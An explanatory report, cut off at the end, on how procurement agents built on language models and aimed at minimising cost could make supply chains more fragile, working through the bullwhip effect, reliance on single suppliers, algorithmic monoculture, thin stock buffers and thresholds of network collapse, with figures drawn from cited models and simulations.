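# How cost-minimising procurement agents could make supply chains more fragile

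## What procurement agents decide and what makes a supply chain fragile

A procurement agent is software that decides what a company buys, how much, when or from whom, without a person approving each decision. Companies have long used computers to calculate routine orders from a formula. The newer agents mostly run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) explains that a formula can use only numbers, such as a stock level or a probability, whereas a language model can also read a storm warning in plain words and decide how far to change the order. Owners usually want these agents to keep costs or stock down. If many agents each do that well, supply chains could become more likely to fail badly when something goes wrong.

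A procurement agent may do ordering, sourcing or both. Ordering means deciding how much to buy and when, from a supplier already chosen. Sourcing means deciding whom to buy from, at what price and on what terms. An ordering agent acts every day or every week on the same few numbers, and its mistakes soon show up as too much stock or too little. A sourcing agent acts less often, by running an auction or bargaining over a contract, and a bad choice may stay hidden until the chosen supplier fails. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which is purely a sourcing job. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for large supermarket chains, one agent does both jobs. It calculates the order quantity for each product and compares suppliers on quality, reliability and price. Flowr would fully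 meet the definition above if a person did not still review and approve the orders.

### One product, four tiers

An importer buys a box of light bulbs from an overseas factory and sells it to a wholesaler, who sells it to a retailer, who sells it to a customer. The factory, importer, wholesaler and retailer are each a tier of the supply chain. Goods move down the chain and orders move up it, so "upstream" means towards the factory and its own suppliers. The simulated chain that Joo and colleagues built has these four tiers and uses numbers small enough for mental arithmetic.

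Customers in that chain want anywhere from zero to eight units a day, four on average. The retailer's order takes two days to reach the wholesaler and the goods take two more to arrive, so the lead time is four days. The retailer will sell about 16 units in that time, and it must already have ordered them. Its supply line is the goods it has ordered but not yet received. Its inventory position is its stock on hand plus its supply line, minus any orders it still owes its customers.

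A common ordering rule, the order-up-to policy, needs only that one figure. Each day the buyer orders whatever brings the inventory position back to a fixed target. Joo and colleagues searched for the cheapest target and got 20 units for the retailer, of which 16 cover expected sales over the lead time and 4 are safety stock, in case customers want more than usual or the wholesaler delivers late. Suppose the retailer ends a day with 3 units on the shelf and 12 on the way. Its position is 15, so it orders 5. A buyer who forgot the 12 would compare 3 with 20, order 17, and do much the same each day until the deliveries began to pile up. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compared this mistake to ordering another dinner every time the waiter walks past because the first one has not come yet.

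The safety stock is only 4 units, one day's average sales, because of the costs set in this chain. A unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and a unit owed to a customer costs 1.0 a day. Adding a unit of stock lowers the expected cost only while the chance of needing it, times 1.0, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times 0.5. These are equal when the chance of a shortage is one third, so the cheapest policy accepts running short about one time in three. That calculation alone would give a safety stock of 2, but the search settled on 4 because the supplier sometimes runs out too. Raising the shortage penalty from 1.0 to 9.5 would lower the acceptable chance of a shortage to one in twenty, so the amount of stock an obedient agent holds depends on the penalty a person chose.

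### What the usual objective leaves out

The objective behind such targets normally has three terms: the purchase price, the cost of holding stock and the penalty for shortages. An ordering agent mostly trades off the holding cost against the shortage penalty, while a sourcing agent tries to lower the price. There is nothing wrong with minimising such a sum, and a company could in principle include any loss it cares about, but in practice companies tend to leave certain losses out.

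The target of 20 is the best one for normal weather, as Joo and colleagues point out, but it may not be for a typhoon. An agent that works from a few uneventful years of sales would also fail to account for rare disruptions, probably without anyone noticing. Preparing for them need not cost much. In *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains*, Snyder and Shen compared stocking plans by their ordinary running cost and by the share of demand that each failed to meet immediately when disruptions struck. The plan that was cheapest in the absence of disruptions was very vulnerable to them. The next cheapest plan cost 2 percent more and had 21 percent fewer stockouts. This is a single example, but they report that small initial increases in cost also brought large gains in reliability in work on where to put warehouses.

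Snyder and Shen similarly argue that a backup supplier is vital when the main supplier may stop supplying, but worth little when only demand is uncertain, because it is then needed only if demand exceeds what the main supplier can make. If an agent's model treats demand as the only uncertainty, dropping the backup would therefore be correct according to that model.

A procurement agent leaves out losses to other firms for a different reason, which is that its own company doesn't bear them. When a valve maker runs out of steel and a pump factory has to stop, the pump factory's lost output doesn't appear in the valve maker's accounts. The cost that one firm bears is its local cost, and the total across the whole chain is the system cost. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models firms that pay to make their supply relationships sturdier, but only as far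 as their own profits justify. The result can be a network that no planner counting every firm's output would choose. Experimenters often avoid this problem by telling each agent to minimise the cost of the whole chain, as Joo and colleagues did. A real company has much less reason to give that instruction, so such experiments may make the agents look better than they would in practice.

An agent that takes the lowest bid every quarter can lose its alternative suppliers, even if no single purchase looks like a mistake. In *Split Award Auctions for Supplier Retention*, purchasing managers at an electronics manufacturer report that suppliers who won nothing in an auction looked for other customers, and that one which had served the PC industry eventually moved into defence contracting. The firm typically had only two to four approved suppliers for a commodity part, and approving a replacement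 takes factory audits and product tests. The paper studies the expense of replacing suppliers, and its model assumes that suppliers always deliver what they promise. But a supplier that has left for another industry also cannot fill in if a fire stops production at the winner's factory.

### Fragility and cascades

A supply chain is fragile if it tends to turn a small or local shock into a large or widespread loss. A shop that sells out of bread every Friday has an ordinary stocking problem, not necessarily a fragile supply chain. A fragile chain may look excellent for years, because a single cheap supplier and a nearly empty warehouse seem efficient when there are no shocks.

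Economists sometimes use "fragile" more narrowly. Elliott and colleagues call a supply network fragile if total output is very sensitive to small shocks that affect the whole economy, such as a slight tightening of credit. In their model, such a shock can make total output fall abruptly, while a fire or a strike at one firm hardly changes it. The broader definition covers both kinds of shock, because a carmaker that loses its only supplier of a part is harmed even if national output barely changes.

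In a cascade, one firm's failure stops other firms, whose failure stops others in turn. In the mechanism Elliott and colleagues describe, a firm making a complex product needs at least one working supplier for every essential input, each of those suppliers needs the same for its own inputs, and so on up the chain. A single missing part is therefore enough to stop production. Snyder and Shen give the example of General Motors in 1998, when strikes at two parts plants led to the shutdown of more than 100 other parts plants and then of 26 assembly plants, leaving dealers' lots empty for months. In Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi's model in *Firms, Failures, and Fluctuations*, a firm's failure can spread to its suppliers as well as its customers.

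Purchasing decisions can make all this more likely by three routes:

- **Growing order swings.** A modest change in what customers buy can become a larger change in the retailer's orders, a larger one again in the wholesaler's, and a violent one at the factory. This is the bullwhip effect. The factory then expands for demand that does not exist, or falls behind on demand that does.
- **Dependence on few suppliers.** When purchases fall on one or two firms, trouble at either of them is trouble for every buyer.
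- **Thin stock.** Stock buys time. With a week's supply in the warehouse a three-day port closure hardly matters, and with one day's supply it reaches the next tier almost at once.

Ordering agents affect how much a company's orders swing and how much stock it holds, while sourcing agents affect how many suppliers it has. These sources of fragility make each other worse, since a company with one supplier and no stock has no backup if that supplier fails.

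One version of the risk is specific to agents. If many companies' agents use similar data and logic, they may all turn to the same supplier or the same spare trucks at once. Gieger and Metzger (2026) raise this possibility in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, an article that otherwise favours the technology. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells supply chain software, so the warning comes from someone whose employer has a commercial interest in the technology. They offer no data for it, however, so it remains an untested conjecture.

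### The beer game

Much of the experimental evidence on ordering comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom exercise that MIT developed to teach managers about delays. Four players each run one tier of a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases of beer to order from the tier above or, at the factory, how many to brew. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel down it, so a case arrives weeks after it is ordered. Only the retailer sees customer demand; the other players see only the orders from the tier below, and the rules forbid them to talk. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, each case owed but not delivered costs $1.00, and the team tries to minimise its total cost.

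In Sterman's version, everyone starts with 12 cases. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Sterman had records of about four dozen games and kept eleven, discarding those with serious bookkeeping errors. In these eleven games, factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, then fell as unwanted beer accumulated. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. Sterman estimated that the average player accounted for only about a third of the beer already on order. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although the only outside change was the single rise in customer demand.

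The game is a simplified model with one product and one supplier per tier. Prices don't change, and the factory can brew any amount. The game can show how swings in orders grow and how stock runs out, but not how agents choose suppliers, and breakdowns happen only if an experimenter adds them to the rules.

### Worse than what?

Supply chains were fragile long before software agents did the buying, so showing that a chain run by agents can fail badly does little to prove that agents make chains more fragile. Proving that would require evidence that a chain run by agents suffers larger or more widespread losses than it would with human buyers or conventional software, given the same demand, suppliers and shock.

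The two comparisons can easily give different results, because Sterman's players did so much worse than a simple formula that an agent could beat people comfortably and still do worse than software a company already owns. Average cost is also the wrong thing to compare, or at least not enough, because the occasional very expensive runs matter most for fragility. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language-model agents play the beer game, and their best set-up cut average costs by up to 80 percent relative to student teams. They also found that agents with low average costs could order very differently from one run of the same game to the next, and occasionally incur enormous costs.

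In real companies, a person and a program often already share ordering decisions. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 combinations of item and store in one supermarket chain, where managers consistently changed the orders that the replenishment system proposed. Such changes do not always improve the orders. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* documents managers ordering less than the system advised just after an item had run out, apparently because they judged demand by sales, which stop when the shelf is empty. But the freedom to change orders also lets a manager who has heard about a coming strike order early. An agent that replaces the manager removes both the good and the bad corrections. It may also replace many people's unrelated mistakes with one mistake that every copy of the agent makes on the same day.

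Nobody appears to have traced a major shortage to a procurement agent, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from theory, simulations in which language models place orders or choose suppliers, and a short record of automated purchasing in companies. Past shortages and statistical studies show how supply chains under human buyers and older software responded to shocks. Other studies test objectives and limits that might keep agents from making supply chains more fragile.

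## Theory of ordering: how cost-minimising orders grow upstream

Sterman traced much of the swing in the beer game to players losing track of the beer they had already ordered. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, argued that the bullwhip effect would occur even without such mistakes. In their models every firm is rational and minimises its own costs, and orders still vary more than sales. If they are right, a procurement agent that kept proper count of its orders would not cure the effect.

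Lee and colleagues begin with four conditions under which there is no bullwhip effect. Demand keeps the same average and spread, so the buyer has nothing to learn from past sales. The supplier can always deliver, after a fixed delay. Placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The cheapest policy is then an order-up-to policy with a fixed target. Each order replaces the last period's sales, so orders vary exactly as much as sales. Lee and colleagues then drop the conditions one at a time, which gives four causes of the bullwhip effect: demand forecasting, rationing, order batching and price changes.

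### Forecasts, batches and discounts

When high sales this week make high sales next week more likely, a sensible buyer responds to a surge by replacing what it sold and raising its stock target, so it orders more than it sold. Lee and colleagues modelled this by letting a fixed share, ρ, of each period's demand carry over into the next, with random noise added. They proved that for any ρ between 0 and 1 the cost-minimising orders vary more than sales, and that the gap widens with the delivery delay. The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, which here is the variance of the buyer's orders divided by the variance of its customers' demand (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). With ρ at one half, their formula gives a ratio of 1.75 with no delivery delay and about 2.8 with a delay of three periods. This happens even though the buyer in the model knows exactly how demand behaves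 and makes no errors.

Batching comes from the fixed cost of an order, such as paperwork or a half-empty truck, which makes it cheaper to order weekly than daily. Suppose five shops each sell an average of 4 units a day, with a variance of 4, and order once every five days. Their combined daily demand has a variance of 20. If each shop's ordering day falls at random, the supplier's daily orders have a variance of 340 under the formula in Lee and colleagues, 17 times that of demand. If all five order on the same day, the variance is 1,620, or 81 times that of demand. If each orders on a different day, the variance is 20, the same as that of demand.

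Agents could either reduce or increase order batching. They make placing an order almost free, which removes one reason to batch, and Lee and colleagues credit the drug wholesaler McKesson's electronic ordering system with smaller, more frequent orders. But thousands of agents that all run at midnight on Monday would recreate the worst case. Something similar has already happened with older planning software. Many assembly plants ran it monthly, and some of their suppliers received more than 70 percent of the month's orders in the last week.

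A buyer whose supplier alternates between a low price and a high one does best with two stock targets, one for each price. In an example from the same paper, the retailer restocks to 100 units when the price is low and only to 30 when it is high. After a discount it buys nothing for three periods, then places modest orders until the next discount. Customer demand follows the same pattern throughout, so the supplier's price changes alone cause the large order and the gap after it. An agent that checks prices all day and is judged by its owner on purchase price would probably miss fewer discounts than a busy human buyer, which could strengthen this effect.

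### How much a forecast adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues put a number on the forecasting cause in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), and they explain the derivation in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. In its simplest form, demand in one period tells nothing about demand in the next. The buyer doesn't know the true average, however, so it estimates it from recent sales. It follows an order-up-to policy and resets the target every period. Two symbols describe the buyer:

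- **p** is the number of past periods whose sales it averages to make the forecast.
- **L** is the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of period t arrives at the start of period t + L. With L = 2 days, Monday evening's order arrives on Wednesday morning.

The result for one tier is:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The formula follows from the ordering rule, under which each order equals the last period's sales plus any change in the target. The target is L times the average of the last p sales figures. Each period, the newest figure replaces the oldest in that average, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between them. The order is therefore (1 + L/p) times the newest figure minus L/p times the oldest. Because the two figures are independent, the variance of the order is [(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²] times the variance of demand, which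 multiplies out to the formula.

The 1 comes from replacing what was sold. The term 2L/p arises because the buyer uses the newest sales figure twice, to replace stock and to forecast demand. Half of 2L²/p² comes from the newest figure entering the average and half from the oldest leaving it. The formula gives a lower bound because a buyer that also re-estimates its safety stock from recent forecast errors adds a little more.

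Suppose sales average 100 and one day happen to reach 110. With L = 2 and p = 10, the average rises by 1 and the target by 2, so the buyer orders 112. Ten days later the 110 drops out of the average, the target falls by 2, and the buyer orders 98 although it sold 100. The supplier therefore receives two unusual orders because of one random rise in sales. With p = 4, those orders would be 115 and 95.

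The supplier treats those orders as its own demand and repeats the procedure, so the ratios multiply from tier to tier. With L = 2 at every tier, the formula gives:

| Periods averaged (p) | One tier | Four tiers, each seeing only the orders from below | Four tiers, all seeing customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | at least 4.8 | 3.88 |
| 4 | 2.5 | at least 39 | 13 |

The four-tier figures compare the factory's orders with final customer demand. A variance 39 times as large means swings about six times as wide. The products in the third column are lower bounds, because the orders that reach the upper tiers already follow a pattern that the same rule amplifies further. An exact calculation across all four tiers, without safety stock, gives about 6.3 and 83.

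The model unrealistically lets a buyer return unwanted stock for free, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference. Arief (2026) checked the one-tier formula in *deepbullwhip*, an open-source supply chain simulator, using 2,000 runs for each setting, and the results matched the formula to within 0.14 percent.

### Agents that re-forecast often

In the formula, amplification depends only on L/p, the ratio of lead time to the length of demand history used in the forecast, so an agent that updates its forecast every day doesn't necessarily amplify more than a planner who does so once a week. A planner who works in weeks, with a lead time of two weeks and ten weeks of history, has an L/p of 0.2 and a bullwhip ratio of 1.48. An agent that works in days, with a lead time of 14 days and 70 days of history, has the same L/p and the same bullwhip ratio. But if the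 agent uses only the last ten days of history, L/p rises to 1.4 and the bullwhip ratio to 7.7. An agent is likely to drift toward a shorter history if it or its owner prioritises responsiveness.

A clever agent also has more things to estimate. Chen and colleagues considered a retailer with steady demand that wrongly fits a trend. Its orders vary more than those of a retailer using the same method without the trend, because it can get one more number wrong. The target is roughly expected demand per period times lead time, so the target also moves whenever a buyer revises its estimate of the lead time. Michna and Nielsen (2013), in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, found that this adds two further terms to the ratio. It could also create a feedback loop in which late deliveries lead agents to expect longer delays, they order more to cover them, and the supplier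 falls further behind.

One of Arief's experiments suggests that one firm's better forecast does little for the chain while its suppliers keep estimating demand from recent orders. In a simulated semiconductor chain with four tiers, only the lowest tier used the forecast under test. The tiers above it estimated demand from the last eight weeks of orders. A constant forecast, a ten-period moving average and a neural network gave almost the same ratio of factory-end orders to final demand, between 427 and 446. Because the forecast changed at only one tier, these similar ratios do not necessarily contradict the points above.

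Those ratios are so high because this chain has long lead times of 2, 4, 12 and 8 weeks. The same ordering policy in a beer-game chain with two weeks at every tier gave a ratio of 10. When Arief replaced the artificial demand with 60 months of real semiconductor sales, the ratio rose from 429 to 66,076. No real factory could receive such orders, which come from a simulation where suppliers have unlimited capacity and fill every order. But the jump suggests that tests on smooth, artificial demand can make an ordering agent look much safer than it is.

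### Ordering more than one needs

A supplier that can't fill every order has to ration what it has, commonly in proportion to the size of each order. Suppose it has 100 units and two buyers each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 80 instead, the orders total 140, so that buyer gets 80/140 of the supply, or about 57 units, and the other gets about 43. The first buyer gains about 7 units by ordering more than it needs, a practice called ration gaming.

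The other buyer has every reason to raise its order too. If both order 80, each is back to 50 units, and the only change is that the supplier now receives orders for 160 when the true need is 120. The escalation has no natural stopping point. If one buyer orders 60, the other can get its full 60 by ordering 90. The first must then order 135 to get its own 60, and so on.

In Lee and colleagues' model, uncertainty about supply limits how much retailers inflate their orders. They order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce, so a retailer that inflates its order may receive all of it and have to pay for the surplus. Even with that risk, each retailer's best order is larger than it would be if supply were unlimited. Free returns and easy cancellation reduce the risk, and an agent that can cancel in seconds at no cost faces hardly any.

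Gaming also amplifies the effect of forecasting. A retailer whose sales jump raises its forecast, guesses that its competitors have seen the same jump, expects a shortage and inflates its order further. Agents that read the same false rumour of a shortage could all inflate their orders within the hour, and a supplier that expanded to meet those orders would be left with idle capacity when the agents cancelled. Some suppliers avoid the problem by sharing out scarce goods according to past sales, as Lee and colleagues report of General Motors. If the two buyers above had equal past sales, each would get 50 whatever it ordered.

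### What shared demand data is worth

If every tier can see what customers buy, no firm needs to forecast from the distorted orders of the firm below. In Chen and colleagues' model, the lead times then add up instead of the ratios multiplying. The top firm in a four-tier chain orders as if it were a single buyer with L = 8, which gives the 3.88 and 13 in the table. Sharing sales data helps most where forecasts fluctuate a lot, but the ratio always stays above 1 because every tier still adjusts its target after every sale.

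The savings in money look smaller. Fangruo Chen, who did not work on the formula, reviewed the models in *Information Sharing and Supply Chain Coordination* (2001). In 1,536 numerical examples from Chen's own model, access to customer demand data cut the chain's costs by 1.75 percent on average and never by more than 9 percent. Cachon and Fisher found an average saving of 2.2 percent and a maximum of 12 percent. Aviv and Federgruen found savings of about 2 percent, most of which went to the supplier. In 2000, Lee and other co-authors calculated significant savings for a manufacturer, but Raghunathan replied that the manufacturer could work out nearly all of the missing information from the retailer's past orders.

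These models mostly assume that demand follows a known pattern and that firms already order sensibly. Sales data should be worth more to firms that forecast badly, or when demand changes in a new way. Still, a retailer that shares its sales data may gain little from doing so, and Lee and colleagues admitted that they could not say why it should share them.

### Is cost minimisation to blame?

Cost-minimising agents need not amplify orders. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, point out that when the average is known and demand is stable and independent from period to period, an order-up-to policy passes demand on unchanged, with a bullwhip ratio of exactly 1. Amplification comes from forecasting, batching, discounts and rationing. For example, an agent that restocks bread to a fixed target from a reliable bakery sends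 orders that vary no more than its customers' demand, however hard it minimises cost.

A low ratio doesn't mean a policy is good either. In Arief's simulation, a buyer that ordered the same amount every week had a ratio of zero, but the top tier avoided a shortage only 3 percent of the time.

The reply is correct, but the protection it describes works mainly in normal times. In a shock, demand shifts, goods run short and prices jump, so the conditions it depends on fail together. A fixed target is then wrong, and someone has to forecast. The theorems of Lee and colleagues then apply, and amplification minimises the single firm's cost. The reply also depends on an agent sticking to its policy, and the language-model agents tested by Long and colleagues did not do so reliably.

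The buyer has little reason of its own to smooth its orders. Disney and Lambrecht explain that swings in those orders mostly raise costs upstream, where the supplier pays for overtime one week and idle machines the next. For some patterns of demand, a buyer can lower its inventory costs by over-reacting to changes in sales. They also note that steadier orders make the buyer's own warehouses and trucks cheaper to run, and may earn it lower prices and faster delivery. An agent would take these benefits into account only if its objective or its data included them, and the effect of today's order on next year's price is easy to leave out.

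## Theory of sourcing and stock: when the cheapest arrangement is fragile

A company with steady orders can still be fragile if it depends on one supplier and keeps little stock. Both choices usually lower its costs, so an agent can make them without miscalculating.

### One supplier or two

Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 million a year on a component. If it buys only from one supplier, it gets a 3 percent discount, which saves $300,000 a year. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that this supplier fails, say because of a factory fire, and the manufacturer loses $20 million of production. A second supplier would prevent that loss. The expected loss is 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000 a year, which is less than the discount. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore drops the second supplier, and the manufacturer is $100,000 a year better off on average.

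Now suppose the failure would cost the manufacturer's customers another $20 million, because they can't get its products. The expected loss across all the firms is $400,000 a year, so the backup is worth its $300,000 cost. But the manufacturer would pay all of that cost and get only half the benefit. With these figures, minimising local cost and minimising system cost lead to different choices whenever the yearly chance of failure is between 0.75 and 1.5 percent. Below that range, a single supplier is better on both measures, and above it, having the backup is better on both.

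Nobody knows the chance of failure that precisely. If it were 2 percent, the manufacturer's own expected loss would be $400,000, and relying on one supplier would be a mistake even if only the manufacturer's own costs counted. Its records would hardly help it distinguish a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one, since the probability of ten years without a failure is 90 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second.

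Frequent scoring makes this worse. If an agent is scored every quarter, about 99.75 percent of its scores cover a quarter with no failure, and in each of those quarters the single supplier looks $75,000 cheaper. An owner who tried several agents and kept the one with the lowest costs would tend to choose one that had dropped its backups.

A low price may also be a sign of risk. In *Split-Award Auctions*, Fugger and Laitenberger model auctions in which suppliers can fail, and find that less reliable suppliers bid more aggressively than reliable ones. An agent that chose on price alone would then tend to pick suppliers more likely to fail than the market average.

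### A hundred buyers with the same favourite

Suppose 100 buyers each use one supplier, and there are ten suppliers to choose from. Each supplier fails with a probability of 1 percent a year, independently of the others. The buyers can spread out evenly or all choose the same one:

| In one year | Ten buyers per supplier | All 100 with one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of buyers whose supplier fails | 1 | 1 |
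| Chance that at least one buyer's supplier fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that most buyers' suppliers fail | 2 in 10 billion | 1% |

When the buyers spread out, small failures are more common, but most buyers lose their supplier only if at least six of the ten suppliers fail in the same year. Each buyer's risk is 1 percent either way, so an agent that looks only at its own company's risk has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

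A hundred simultaneous losses are probably more than 100 times as bad as one, so concentration is likely to increase the average harm. If one of ten equally busy suppliers fails, the other nine need to produce about 11 percent more to serve its customers, which they might manage with overtime. But if the only busy supplier fails, the other nine have to increase production from almost nothing.

Spreading orders across suppliers helps only if the suppliers' failures are independent. Ten suppliers that all buy a chemical from the same plant share that plant's risk, and an agent that checks only its direct suppliers would miss this.

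Human buyers also crowd towards a cheap supplier, but with agents, many companies may be using the same software to choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shock the algorithm can't handle will make all its users fail together, just as one disease can wipe out a farm planted with a single crop.

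Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had used its own judgement, its first choice would often still have been available, and under the model's assumptions an independent first choice is better on average than a shared second choice. The theorem also assumes that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people on average if neither used it.

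This carries over to purchasing when buyers compete for something that only one of them can have, such as the last free production slot at a chip factory. If the best supplier can serve everyone, agents that all choose it do no worse in normal times, but they could all lose their supplier at once. Even when buyers do compete, the harm without shocks may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That result concerns the quality of the matches and doesn't cover the harm to buyers when the one supplier they all use fails. Experiments with simulated markets can test whether agents do crowd onto one supplier.

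### How losing suppliers disappear

The calculation with 100 buyers holds the number of suppliers at ten, but the nine without orders would eventually leave the market. If each had a 20 percent chance of leaving every quarter, on average fewer than four would remain after a year, and one or two after two years.

*Split Award Auctions for Supplier Retention*, the paper in which purchasing managers described a supplier leaving for defence contracting, models this process. In the model, a supplier that wins more business is more likely to be available next time. The buyer minimises its long-run costs, including the cost of finding and approving replacements. The paper's main result is that this buyer should generally split its orders, giving some to suppliers that are not the cheapest. An agent that minimised costs over a long enough period would therefore protect some of its alternative suppliers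 purely to save money.

Competition is one reason to protect alternative suppliers. In the paper's example of a one-off auction, suppliers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected price with n bidders is 2/(n + 1), for n of two or more. The expected price is 0.40 with four bidders and 0.67 with two. A buyer with only one bidder may have to pay 1. An agent that awards everything to the lowest bidder can therefore save money this quarter but face higher prices later if the losing suppliers leave the market.

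This protects a supply chain less when approving suppliers is more expensive, because the buyer in the model then keeps fewer of them and may even split its orders less. Yet the parts whose suppliers take longest to approve are probably also the hardest to replace after a fire. The model also has only one buyer. If there were 100, each would prefer that the others paid to keep a spare supplier in business.

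However, a second supplier doesn't always cost more. Fugger and Laitenberger found that buying from several suppliers can make them compete harder, because missing out on a contract becomes less attractive. Where that happens, the 3 percent discount for a sole supplier would shrink, and an agent that only minimises cost might keep two suppliers.

### When a delay becomes a stoppage

When stock is thin, a late delivery can stop a factory and make its own deliveries late in turn. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, studied when such delays die out and when they keep growing. In their model, each firm's delay in a given round is

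delay = max(longest delay among its suppliers in the last round − B, 0) + a new random delay

B is the buffer, which for a manufacturer is roughly the number of days it can keep working without a delivery. Each firm depends on K others and has to wait for the slowest, so only the longest delay matters.

Moran and colleagues solved a version in which firms depend on a fresh random set of K others each round, and new delays are mostly short but occasionally long (they follow an exponential distribution). If the average new delay is one day, the critical buffer B\* is the solution above 1 of

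B\* × e^(1 − B\*) = 1/K

With K = 2, this gives a critical buffer of 2.68 days. Delays stay bounded if every firm has a buffer of 2.8 days, but if every firm has only 2.5 days, the average delay grows by 0.18 days per round, so the typical firm is about 18 days late after 100 rounds. More complicated products need larger buffers. With K = 10, the critical buffer is 4.89 days.

One firm trimming its buffer from 2.8 to 2.5 days would hardly affect such a large network. An agent could try the cut, see nothing go wrong, and reasonably conclude that it was safe, but the network would be at risk if most agents did the same.

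The model assumes, favourably for firms, that the buffer is back at full size every round. In practice, stock used up in one delay may not be there for the next. In *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) let stock run down and gave each firm its own random production shocks. They again found a critical level of stock. The economy keeps going if stock is above that level, but a large economy with less stock almost certainly collapses eventually, even though each shock hits only one firm. Swings in total output grow sharply as stock falls towards the critical level, which might give some warning.

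Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards the critical level because stock is expensive. Their model does not include the cost of stock, so this is their argument rather than a result of the model.

The model also supports a good argument for agents. The collapse no longer happens when firms have enough alternative suppliers and can move their orders before a shortage spreads. Software that detects a missed delivery and contacts other suppliers within minutes could move orders much faster than a purchasing department. But it would still need suppliers with spare capacity, and repeatedly awarding contracts to the lowest bidder tends to remove them.

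A well-chosen set of suppliers is also less useful when firms hold no stock. Feld and Barthelemy (2025), in *Critical demand in a stochastic model of flows in supply networks*, simulated networks in which firms' capacity varied randomly. Without stock, the lowest production in the network determined how much demand it could meet, and the network's shape mattered only once firms could store inputs.

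### A network that fails all at once

Elliott and colleagues' model, in which a firm needs at least one working supplier for every essential input, has a threshold of its own. It depends on four quantities:

- **m** is the number of essential inputs each firm needs.
- **n** is the number of possible suppliers of each input.
- **x** is the probability that a given supply relationship works.
- **r** is the share of firms that can produce, which Elliott and colleagues call reliability.

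A particular supplier delivers with probability xr, because the relationship has to work and the supplier has to be able to produce. All n suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − xr)^n, so at least one delivers with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs this to happen for all m inputs. In a very deep network, suppliers are in the same position as their customers, so the same r appears on both sides:

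r = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the equation simplifies to 1 = x × u(2 − u)² whenever r is above zero, where u = xr. The maximum of u(2 − u)² is 32/27, at u = 2/3, so r can be above zero only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. At that value of x, r is 64/81, or about 0.79. Below it, the only solution is r = 0, so a tiny fall in x can take the network from 79 percent of firms producing to none.

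Real supply chains are not infinitely deep. Starting from raw-material firms that always work and applying the right-hand side of the equation once per tier gives:

| Chance that a relationship works (x) | Firms producing after ten tiers | Firms producing after unlimited tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | under 0.1% | 0% |

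With ten tiers, output drops steeply rather than all at once. The fall from 0.90 to 0.85 reduces output by ten percentage points, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.80 reduces it by another 45.

Backup suppliers make a large difference in this model. Adding a third supplier for every input lowers the threshold from 0.84 to about 0.65. With only one supplier per input, a firm with two inputs and five tiers above it needs 62 relationships to work at the same time. If each works 99 percent of the time, the firm can produce only 54 percent of the time. With two suppliers per input, it can produce 99.98 percent of the time. The manufacturer in the first example accepted a 1 percent risk for a sensible price, but if every tier in this single-supplier chain did the same, the firm at the end would be unable to produce 46 percent of the time.

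Real economies work more than 54 percent of the time, even though many firms have only one supplier for some parts. Firms hold stock, repair broken relationships and redesign products, and the model leaves most of this out. Golub, who co-wrote the model, makes a similar point with Calvó López in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, which argues that whole economies adapt far better than single companies because they have more ways to substitute.

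The cliff also disappears if each firm needs only one input that might fail to arrive, or if buyers can turn to whichever suppliers are currently working, as they can for standard goods. In both cases, output falls gradually as x falls. With x at 0.84, two inputs and two attempts to buy each, Elliott and colleagues' formula for the second case gives 95 percent of firms producing. Agents that buy copier paper or ordinary screws therefore pose little danger of this kind. The danger lies in custom parts, for which a buyer has only a few possible suppliers and can't quickly add another.

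### Why firms stop near the edge

Firms in the model can raise x by spending money on their supply relationships, for example by visiting suppliers, questioning odd instructions or finding additional suppliers. A planner for the whole network would never leave x just above the threshold, because a slight increase there adds so much output that more spending is always worthwhile.

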